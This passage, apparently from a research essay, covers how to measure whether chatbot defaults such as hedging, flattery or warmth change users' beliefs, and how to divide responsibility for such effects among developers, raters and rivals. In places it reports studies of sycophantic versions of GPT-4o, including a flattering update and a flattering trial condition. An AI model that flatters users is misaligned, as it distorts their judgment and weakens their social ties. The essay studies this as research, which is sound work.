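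- **Saved models.** Developers often withdraw old models. Keeping them available to researchers would preserve the first row of the table above, the distance between the first model and the anchor.

The most direct way to measure the loop is to train two copies of a model, one with text from after 2022 and one without, while keeping the amount of text and all later training the same. The difference between their answers would show how much recent writing affects the model's stance. However, that difference would include every change in what people wrote, some of which may come from events such as a war or an election rather than from AI.

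A third copy could be trained on recent text after a detector had removed the AI-written pages. Comparing it with the copy trained on all recent text would give a rough estimate of what pasted text contributes. The remaining pages would still contain opinions people had absorbed from earlier models, so this comparison would probably underestimate the loop's full effect. Using smaller models would make all three training runs much cheaper, but they might respond to recent text differently from the models people use.

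## What each kind of study could establish

Training copies of a model on different text, as proposed above, could show how recent writing affects a model's answers, but not how those answers affect people. Every design described so far leaves a similar gap. For each of the eight cases, the table lists the link with the best evidence in the chain from a developer's decision to a change in the population, and an important link that researchers still have to assume.

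| Case | What varied | What researchers measured | For how long | Link identified | Link assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | ChatGPT's release | Words in podcasts | 18 months | A measure of the whole population moved | A particular training decision gave the model its vocabulary |
| Writing assistants | Suggestions or none | Similarity of texts | Mostly one session | Suggestions change what people write | The writers themselves change |
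| Opinion experiments | The model's stance | Agreement with a view | Minutes, with a few follow-ups after a month | Outputs change opinions | People meet such outputs in ordinary use |
| Social media feeds | Order of posts, or access | Political attitudes | Five weeks to three months | What a feed does to existing users | What it does over years and to everyone else |
| Italy's block | Access to ChatGPT | Programmers' output | Four weeks | Access affects work | Beliefs respond too, and to a specific choice |
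| GPT-4o update | Version of the model | Ratings and return visits | Days at full release | A training decision changed outputs | Users' beliefs changed |
| Grok and rivals | Company | Slant of answers, politics of users | One point in time | Answers differ somewhat, and so do some groups of users | The answers explain the users' views |
| Training on AI text | Amount of AI text online | Share of web pages | About three and a half years | Outputs reach the web in large amounts | People and later models absorb their values |

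### The price of isolating one choice

Studies that come closer to isolating a single value choice tend to measure narrower outcomes over shorter periods. Tsirtsis and colleagues isolated one guideline in Grok's instructions but measured only the text Grok produced. Experimenters who gave models different stances measured people's opinions, but mostly within the hour. The podcast study covers 18 months of ordinary speech, but it examines only ChatGPT's release as a whole.

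What each kind of study can establish depends mostly on what the researchers control. Outside researchers can change a single instruction, but they have to pay participants for every week of their time. Product launches reach whole countries for years, but they change many things at once. Only a developer can change one thing for many people and keep the change in place.

Joining the best-supported links from different studies can still leave the whole chain doubtful. Someone who is 80% confident in each of the five links, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident in all five. The findings may also not combine, because OpenAI's update and the best experiment on flattery involved different degrees of flattery.

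### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Longer trials avoid some of these problems. The best known is the MIT and OpenAI study that came up in connection with the GPT-4o update, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. The two voices differed only in their instructions, so comparing them comes closest to testing a value choice.

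In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who were free to choose their topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

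These differences are open to doubt.

An online summary of Fang and colleagues' paper lists no main effects of the conditions. The published differences come from comparing people with the same daily use, but the assigned version affected that use, which was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day may be lonelier to begin with than someone who talks to an engaging voice for that long. Adjusting for use can therefore bring back some of the prior differences between groups that random assignment was meant to remove.

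Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, which self-selection could explain. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall might be due to the holidays or the season. None of the four main outcomes (loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use) was a moral or political belief.

### Do beliefs change over several weeks?

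The clearest evidence that they can comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations, at five strengths. The colder versions were formal and distant, while the warmer ones joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship.

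People who used the warmer versions for a month believed more strongly that AI systems are really conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a separate trial, people who had talked to the model only once showed no significant difference a month later (0.9 points). This suggests that repetition matters, but the two groups also differed in how recently they had used the model. The month-long trial doesn't show whether the difference would last through a month without the model.

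The study also compared warm versions with cold ones and tested nothing in between. By its own measure, the typical model released in 2025 was only mildly warm, so a realistic change to a default would probably have a smaller effect.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI flattery on 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no assigned AI. People with the flattering version became less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's was also 0.37 points weaker.

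This trial is especially useful because it included a neutral version, whereas Cheng and colleagues had compared flattery only with disapproval. Flattered participants felt more certain of their views than challenged ones, but not significantly more certain than those given the neutral version. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Disapproval may therefore explain a good part of Cheng and colleagues' result, although the questions were different.

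Flattery also had no significant effect on intellectual humility, but with about 340 people per group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

Political effects of a single conversation often fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 standard deviations relative to a control group, but a week later the difference was 0.05 and no longer significant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of its chatbots' effects on polarization had disappeared after a month or more.

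By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that over a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Perhaps people remember an argument about a policy, while their feelings about a party depend on the latest news. If so, we can't reliably predict how long a change in one kind of belief will last from measurements of another.

### Dropouts, new versions and the missing non-users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of studying people who use chatbots for months or years. Randomized trials can isolate a cause, but participants drop out and may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Field studies observe natural use but can't separate the chatbot's effects from other influences, and companies hold most of the data. Simulating users costs little and puts nobody at risk, but simulated users become less realistic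 over long periods and can't reveal effects that are absent from the model's training data.

Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations over long periods and measure how the users change. They point out that ten mentions of depression in one conversation mean something different from one mention a week for ten weeks. They also warn that software that infers someone's state of mind from their messages needs careful validation, since a person may never mention what is troubling them.

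Wang and colleagues' field study of Reddit could not observe who had used ChatGPT, so citing it as a measurement of how interactions with models altered people's views is too generous.

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is a serious problem even when people are well paid. The MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981 after dropouts and exclusions. Each person who finished received $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 350 of 527 people returned for a second session. Kirk and colleagues, however, kept 89% of their participants.

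Suppose a chatbot moves the people who finish a study by 3 points and would not have moved those who leave. If 11% leave, the average effect on everyone is about 2.7 points. If 61% leave, it is about 1.2 points. The researchers measure a 3-point effect in both cases.

Dropout is a bigger problem if one group loses more people than another. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people with an AI failed to finish, compared with 10% of those without one. The published test showed no significant difference in attrition, but its p-value fits a comparison of only the three AI groups. If all four groups started at about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of nearly six points. The gap is understandable, since twelve conversations are more work than two surveys, but it makes the comparison with no AI less reliable than the comparison between versions of the AI.

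Changes in the models are harder to deal with. Ibrahim and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o throughout, and Kirk and colleagues used a model they could run themselves, so their treatments were stable but soon outdated. A survey that follows ordinary ChatGPT users for a year covers current models, but those models can change during the study. If the model leans left for six months and right for the next six, the survey may find no change even though both versions influenced people.

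Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends asking models the same questions every day or week, which would reveal changes that companies don't announce. Researchers could use this record to decide when to look for a change in users, but it wouldn't show whether one occurred.

People who use no AI are also becoming scarce, and as the remaining non-users become more unusual, they become a worse comparison group. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that generative AI use in the Korea Media Panel Survey rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025. In Spill's *How AI is shaping elections*, 93.1% of 2,137 British adults surveyed in 2026 had tried a chatbot. That figure seems high next to the American surveys, and it counts anyone who has tried a chatbot, not only regular users.

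This matters much less for research on value choices, which can compare regular users of two versions.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose researchers measure an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with the usual 5% significance test. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / effect)².

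The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the effect is squared, an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

| Effect | People per group, assigned individually | People per group, assigned in communities of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,090 | 12,000 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 108,000 |
| 0.3 points | 109,000 | 1.2 million |

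Persuasion experiments can use small samples because the effects they measure are large. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports shifts of about 10 points in experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and detecting a shift that large takes about 100 people per group.

A default would usually do much less. Luettgau and colleagues found that as many as 32% of British chatbot users used one to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. If a default moved only those people, by 3 points, the average among all users would move by about 1 point. The section on opinion experiments gave a rough estimate of 0.3 points for a whole country. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points would take 218,000 people split between two groups, nearly three times as many as took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

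A study needs far fewer people if it also asks them the same question before the experiment. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, researchers need only 36% as many people, or about 39,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.3 points.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment comparing ordinary chatbot use with use of a version instructed to give balanced perspectives. With the planned 600 to 900 participants split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 5 to 6 points, or about 3 points if the analysis adjusts for participants' earlier answers. It would be worth running, but finding no effect would be only weak evidence that a mild default has none.

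To capture spillovers, which the feed trials mostly missed, researchers have to assign whole communities. People in the same community read the same local news and talk to each other, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 strangers. If their answers correlate at 0.01, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.01 = 10.99.

Even such a tiny correlation means the study needs eleven times as many answers. If researchers survey only 100 of the people they assign in each community, the factor falls to about 2, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 19,500 answers per group instead of 108,000. But they would then need 195 communities per group instead of 108.

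Assigning whole languages is much less precise, because there are so few. With ten languages in each group and the same correlation, a developer could reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more, even if it surveyed millions of people. Opinions probably also differ more between languages than between neighbouring towns, so surveys from before the change would be essential.

### An experiment only a developer could run

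The most informative feasible study would start with one default, such as whether a model hedges on moral questions. Hedging is a good candidate partly because *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026), a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, suggests that a model can lower people's certainty in their views more easily than raise it.

The developer would randomly choose a few hundred communities to receive the more direct version, while similar communities kept the hedging one. Universities and employers that provide a chatbot to everyone might work well, because their members talk to each other and mostly use the same product. Towns would be more representative, but people travel and companies often know users' locations only roughly.

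Elsewhere, the developer would keep a long-term holdout, a small random group of users who stay on the old default after everyone else moves to the new one. The holdout would measure the direct effect over a year or more, and the communities would show how much influence spreads between people.

The developer should give both groups each new model, with the old hedging default for the holdout and the new default for the other group. If the holdout kept the old model entirely, its users would soon have a worse chatbot than everyone else, and the groups would no longer differ only in hedging. The developer would have to check with every release that hedging is still the only difference, since the same instruction may affect two models differently.

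The developer and outside researchers would register in advance which beliefs they will measure, when, and how large a difference they would consider important. They should include a few beliefs that hedging ought not to affect. If those change too, the comparison is probably flawed. Outside researchers would then analyse the data and be free to publish whatever they find, as the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 were. The developer would also have to log every other change to the product, a record Meta's researchers lacked.

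The required numbers are small for a large company. If one in fifty users answers a survey, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's A/B test, the company would need to invite 490,000 users per group to get 9,800 answers from each. Here too, the surveys should include people who have stopped using the chatbot.

### Consent and commercial interests

Companies already change their models' defaults for everyone without asking, so it seems odd to object only when they assign defaults at random. If reasonable people disagree about which default is better, assigning users either one doesn't seriously wrong them. Measuring the effects raises a separate problem, because political and moral views are sensitive and someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service hasn't agreed to let researchers link those views to private conversations.

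The developer should therefore ask for consent before surveying people or using their chat records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking again during a long study, since people may forget what they agreed to or change their minds. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants consented to sharing their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the conversations on.

Consent is harder to obtain when the developer assigns whole communities to a version, because a resident who refuses to answer a survey still can't avoid neighbours who have used the new one. Letting people switch defaults would respect their choices, but it would turn the study into an encouragement design, which would need more participants. The developer should also avoid testing defaults it expects to harm people, avoid running the experiment in the months before an election, and agree in advance on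 which results would end it.

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse. A holdout costs money to maintain, and a finding that a default changes millions of people's beliefs would invite lawsuits and regulation. The more harmful default may also be the more popular one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three versions of a chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

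The company also has a decent reason of its own to run long holdouts. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A company that relies on short tests may therefore overestimate how much its users will value a warm personality. This is not a reason to let outsiders publish the results, however.

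### What EU law can require

If developers won't share data voluntarily, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 may help. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data through a national regulator to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or civic debate. A chatbot company must provide this access only for a service that the European Commission has designated as a very large online platform or search engine, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

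The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the models themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so a gradual change in people's beliefs could arguably count. But the Act doesn't specifically require providers to measure users' beliefs, and it doesn't give academics a general right to access chat data.

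Neither law lets researchers make a company randomize a default, and ordinary chat records don't solve the problem of self-selection. Where researchers have a right to data, they should first ask for records of A/B tests, because the company has already assigned versions at random in those tests.

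## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

Suppose a developer runs such an experiment and finds that its model's hedging default makes users one point less certain of their moral views, on average. We would then know the default's average effect, but not who should be held responsible for it. We couldn't tell from the average which users changed because of the default. Many people helped produce the default, and rival companies' models may have had the same effect.

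### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort responsibility, and that we should instead look at what each person caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

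The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, summarises her argument. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, and separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program. The program also depends on other programs and on hardware, any of which can fail. The paper adds that machine learning involves even more people, because one group may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it, and because companies often build on models that somebody else trained.

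In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2011), van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, describes the gap as a case where we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but none of its members. The book also separates backward-looking responsibility, such as blame or a duty to pay, from the forward-looking duty to ensure that something happens. A gap in blame may be tolerable if somebody still has the job of fixing the AI model.

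For the hedging default, the contributors might include the following people and companies.

| Contributor | What they did | Their likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Preferred hedged answers | They compared one pair of answers at a time |
| Reward designers | Decided how much those preferences count | They didn't approve the release |
| Executives | Approved the release | They saw only summaries of the tests |
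| Deploying businesses | Put the model into a homework app | They didn't train it |
| Users | Asked moral questions and repeated the answers | They never saw the direct version |
| Journalists | Copied the hedged style into their articles | They were trying to be fair |
| Rival developers | Trained similar models | They made their decisions independently |

Each defence is partly true. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models. Businesses that adapt a model for customers are closer to any harm but often have less technical skill. Users know their own purposes but may not know the model's faults.

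But the defences aren't equally good. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A rater who chose between two answers about veganism could hardly have predicted a resulting change in public opinion. An executive who could have asked for a test of the model's effects but didn't has a much weaker excuse.

### Did the model change this person's mind?

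Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, and afterwards 33% of the users and 30% of the non-users believe that eating animals is wrong. For a user who holds this belief, the probability of necessity is the chance that they would not have held it without the chatbot.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this quantity its formal definition. In *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), he and Jin Tian worked out what data can reveal about it. If p₁ is the share of believers among users and p₀ the share among non-users, and p₁ is the larger, then the probability of necessity lies between

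(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Here the lower limit is 0.03 / 0.33, or 9%, and the upper limit is 0.33 / 0.33, or 100%. The range is wide because very different populations can produce the same two percentages. The table describes three possible populations of 1,000 people.

| | Chatbot puts nobody off the belief | Puts 100 people off | Puts 300 people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it with or without the chatbot | 300 | 200 | 0 |
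| Believe it only with the chatbot | 30 | 130 | 330 |
| Believe it only without the chatbot | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Never believe it | 670 | 570 | 370 |
| Probability of necessity | 30/330 = 9% | 130/330 = 39% | 330/330 = 100% |

In every column, 330 people believe it with the chatbot and 300 without. The true figure is 9% only if the chatbot turned nobody away from the belief, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This is often reasonable for a poison, which rarely cures anyone, but much less so for opinions, because some people become more set in their views when a chatbot argues with them. A model that agrees with everyone, as GPT did on abortion in Timoneda's tests, could leave the share of believers at 30% in both groups and still be the reason many users hold their view.

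Data on people who choose for themselves can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a painkiller. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, which gives a lower limit of only 12.5% on the probability that the drug caused his death. But among 2,000 patients who chose freely, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

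1. If none of the 2,000 had taken the drug, the trial implies that 28 of them would have died.
2. The patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths.
3. So none of the patients who took the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused both of their deaths.

The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, ignoring sampling error. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to give such a clear result, but a company could also use the method to study a chatbot, by comparing a randomized test with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to use it. The test and the survey would have to cover the same kind of people at about the same time, which is hard when models and opinions keep changing.

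Survey answers also usually fall on a scale with more than two levels, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives similar limits for such scales. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how partial knowledge of the causes can narrow the limits further. Neither method can identify which individuals changed their minds because of the model.

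### Two changes that work only together

Suppose neither of two changes to a model's training affects users' opinions on its own, but making both moves those opinions by 6 points. Something like this may have happened with the GPT-4o update.

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose changes A and B to an AI model together move opinions by 6 points, but neither change alone moves them. Each change is then a but-for cause of all 6 points. Both attributions are correct, but they add up to 12 points, so they can't be shares of a 6-point effect.

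The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 6 |
| B, then A | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

This seems fair, but the shares depend on whom we count. If the release also needed an executive's approval, each of the three necessary contributions gets 2 points. If one team made both changes, it gets 4 points when we count the changes separately, but only 3 when we count the team as a single contributor. A company could also reduce everyone's share by requiring ten signatures instead of one, which would recreate the problem of many hands.

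Calculating Shapley values for real training changes would be expensive. A developer would need to know the effect of every combination of changes, which would require four versions of the model for two changes and 1,024 for ten. Each version would need its own group of users.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a more practical record for harms caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers would log where each component came from and who is responsible for it, then estimate how much it contributed to a harmful event. This could work well for a single event, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. A gradual loss of moral certainty would not appear in a log as one event, but the same records would help researchers reconstruct who changed the model and when.

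Even a perfect division of the effect would not show how much each person is to blame. An engineer who made change A after careful tests gets the same 3 points as a colleague who made change B despite a warning, though the colleague is more to blame. Unlike damages, blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two engineers knowingly work together to make a model deceive people, each can be fully to blame.

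*Faultless responsibility* goes much further, arguing that when many harmless actions combine into a harmful one, everyone who causally contributed should by default bear full moral responsibility, whatever they intended. This closes the gap that van de Poel and colleagues describe, and it gives everyone in the network a reason to watch for harm. But it would make a rater fully responsible for a shift in public opinion unless someone had grounds to override the default. It seems better to take into account from the start what the person knew and could have done.

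### "Our competitors would have done the same"

Suppose that two companies' models are each enough to move opinions by 6 points, and that the same people use both. If only one company had trained its model differently, opinions would still have moved by 6 points. Under the but-for test, each company is therefore responsible for 0 points, although together they caused the whole change. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. This may be common with chatbots, since models from different companies often push people's writing in the same direction.

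Thompson discusses officials who use a version of this defence, saying that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. He replies that if we accept this excuse from one person, we have to accept it from all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore adopts a modified test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been sufficient for it. By this test, both companies caused the change. The Shapley value also credits both, again giving each 3 points, because whichever comes first adds 6 and the other adds nothing.

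Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. "The public became less certain" may be true whatever one company does, but whether "this company's model gave 50 million people hedged answers about euthanasia" is true depends on what that company does. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and Van Hees propose a further condition, avoidance potential, to make precise the idea that we can hold someone responsible only if we could reasonably have demanded that they act otherwise. A company can often meet such a demand even if it can't stop the wider change, because it controls its own model.

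The defence is weaker still if the rival's effect is only hypothetical. Even if a company's users would have moved to a competitor had it made its chatbot more direct, that company still influenced them. A company making this defence also needs evidence that the competitor would have had the same effect, since rival models sometimes behave very differently, as the six systems in Timoneda's tests did on abortion.

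Overdetermination does matter when choosing a remedy. If every popular model hedges, ordering one company to stop may achieve little, and a regulator would have to change the practice across the industry. Overdetermination also limits the credit a company can claim. A developer that denies responsibility because its rivals would have had the same effect can't also claim that its model is making the public better informed.

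### What a miscarriage drug could teach about chatbots

Courts have had to assign responsibility without knowing who caused a particular injury. In the California Supreme Court case *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. She alleged that the drug had given her a tumour and that the companies had not adequately tested it or warned people about it. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills.

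The court let her case go ahead. If she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question. Suppose a company sold 10% of the DES that injured 1,000 women equally. It probably injured about 100 of them. If it paid a tenth of the damages in all 1,000 cases, its total payments would roughly match the harm it did.

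Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority's reply is reasonable for DES because the errors roughly cancel out over many cases, but they might not for beliefs. Suppose company A has 60% of users and shifts their beliefs by 1 point, while company B has 40% and shifts theirs by 3. Company A adds 0.6 points to the average change and company B adds 1.2, so company A caused a third of the change but would pay for 60% of it. People also use several chatbots, whereas each pill Sindell's mother took came from one manufacturer.

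The more basic difference is that market shares helped settle which company was responsible, on the assumption that DES had caused the injury. With beliefs, we usually don't know whether any chatbot caused the change, and we can't find that out from market shares.

Another legal rule does address whether an exposure caused an outcome. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. Under the formula above, if p₁ is more than twice p₀ and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is above 50%, so the exposure more likely than not caused the outcome. The rule is cautious, because the true probability can be above 50% even when the risk has not doubled.

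If applied to beliefs, the rule would favour rare ones. The figures in the table are invented and based on the assumption that the model dissuades nobody from the belief.

| | Without the model | With the model | Probability of necessity | People changed, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common moral view | 30% | 33% | 9% | 30,000 |
| A rare delusion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 67% | 2,000 |

A court that required a doubled risk could hold the developer responsible for the delusion but not for the moral view, although the model changed 15 times as many minds on the moral question. That may be right for individual claims, since each deluded user has a much stronger case. But the same rule would miss nearly all small changes in common opinions if it were used to judge influence on a whole society. Even a 20-point effect, like those in Chen, Kalla and Le's persuasion experiment, would not double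 the share of believers if 30% of people already held the view.

Climate scientists use the same arithmetic for whole populations, running climate models with and without human emissions and comparing how often an extreme heatwave occurs. If emissions raise its yearly chance from 1% to 4%, 75% of the risk is due to them. Nobody has to prove that the heatwave would have been impossible without emissions. One could then divide that 75% among countries by how much each has emitted.

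This is a better model for public opinion than a single lawsuit because it allows for many causes acting together and measures a change in probability. But climate scientists can use well-tested physics to simulate a world without emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Nobody has a comparable model of how a society forms its beliefs, and a million conversations with one chatbot may have quite different effects from a million with another. Researchers would have to estimate the counterfactual world from experiments, which mostly leave out spillovers and adjustments by the media.

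### Beliefs people adopt for reasons

DES could injure someone who had never agreed to the risk or even heard of the drug. By contrast, a user who changes her mind about eating animals may have weighed a chatbot's argument and found it convincing. The chatbot can be a but-for cause of her new belief, but she is also responsible for it, much as a student is responsible for views she formed after a good lecture. We don't normally expect lecturers to pay damages for convincing people.

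This comparison is less helpful when users don't notice the influence, as with the slanted writing assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Users can't properly assess a slant they don't notice, so the developer bears more of the responsibility for it. Deception also shifts responsibility toward the developer, because users may reason well from the model's false claims.

Cancer is also clearly bad, whereas a change in belief may be an improvement. If a model raises the share of people who know that vaccines don't cause autism, its developer deserves some credit. Before awarding damages for a change in views on euthanasia or animal ethics, a court would have to decide which opinion was harmful, and courts shouldn't have that power. It would be safer to look for harms that people with opposing views can recognise, such as deception, hidden persuasion or encouragement to leave all moral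 judgments to a machine.

### Responsibility without a proven outcome

Perhaps developers should answer for how they handle a risk, even if nobody can prove what came of it. We punish drunk drivers who get home safely because they put other people at a risk they should not have to bear. A chatbot company might likewise answer for releasing a default it had good reason to expect would mislead people, failing to measure its effects, or failing to disclose a change.

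Thompson provides some support for this. He argues that to be responsible, executives don't have to foresee the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly should expect them to cut corners on safety, and one who rewards a model for pleasing users should expect flattery. Thompson also proposes "prospective design responsibility", in which an organisation that has identified what went wrong gives named people the job of monitoring its structure and correcting faults. If they neglect this job, we know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it.

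These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these requirements can conflict, because insiders often know most. An AI company's employees can see its training records and test results but depend on it for their salaries. Outside evaluators are more independent but may see only what the company gives them.

The case for a duty to measure is especially strong because developers control most of the evidence. If they had to answer only for proven effects, a company that never studied its users' beliefs would be safer than one that did. The California court made a related argument about DES. It noted that selling a drug with such delayed effects had played a large part in making proof unavailable, though it did not blame the companies for the missing proof. A developer that changes a default for everyone at once and keeps no comparison group prevents proof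 much more directly.

The main objection is that all this punishes companies for influence that nobody has shown. Sindell had a tumour, but a regulator might fine a developer over a change in opinion that never happened. The feed trials and rough estimates for chatbots suggest many effects could be small. Newspapers, teachers and churches also influence beliefs without measuring the results. A government allowed to punish "risky" influence could also use this power against models that criticise it.

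This objection is strong against fines based only on foreseeable risk, because almost any default could foreseeably influence someone. Before imposing a fine, a regulator should at least have experimental evidence that the behaviour misleads people, and should not treat a disliked opinion as the harm. The objection is much weaker against a duty to disclose. Requiring a company to publish a dated record of changes to its model's behaviour does not penalise the company for influencing people, and anyone can check whether it has complied without knowing what users believe.

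A duty to measure falls between these two. It seems justified for companies with hundreds of millions of users, which already run randomized tests and could add questions about beliefs at modest cost. The same study could cost a small developer more than its product earns, and would probably include too few people to detect a realistic effect. Companies should be penalized for failing to run or report an adequate test, but not for finding no effect, even if later research finds one.

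Such duties also have to fall on the right company. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act divides obligations by role, but a business may have to assess risks without timely information from the other companies. Some makers of tools that AI agents use fall outside the Act's main categories. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect. Under a similar division of duties for effects on beliefs, the developer would have to measure the effect of its model's default, while a business that instructs the model to take a side would have to measure the effect of that instruction.

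If a company finds that its default changes people's beliefs and keeps the default, it is choosing to have that effect, and it should be ready to defend the choice to the people whose beliefs it is changing. It may have good reasons, for example that the new beliefs are better supported by evidence.
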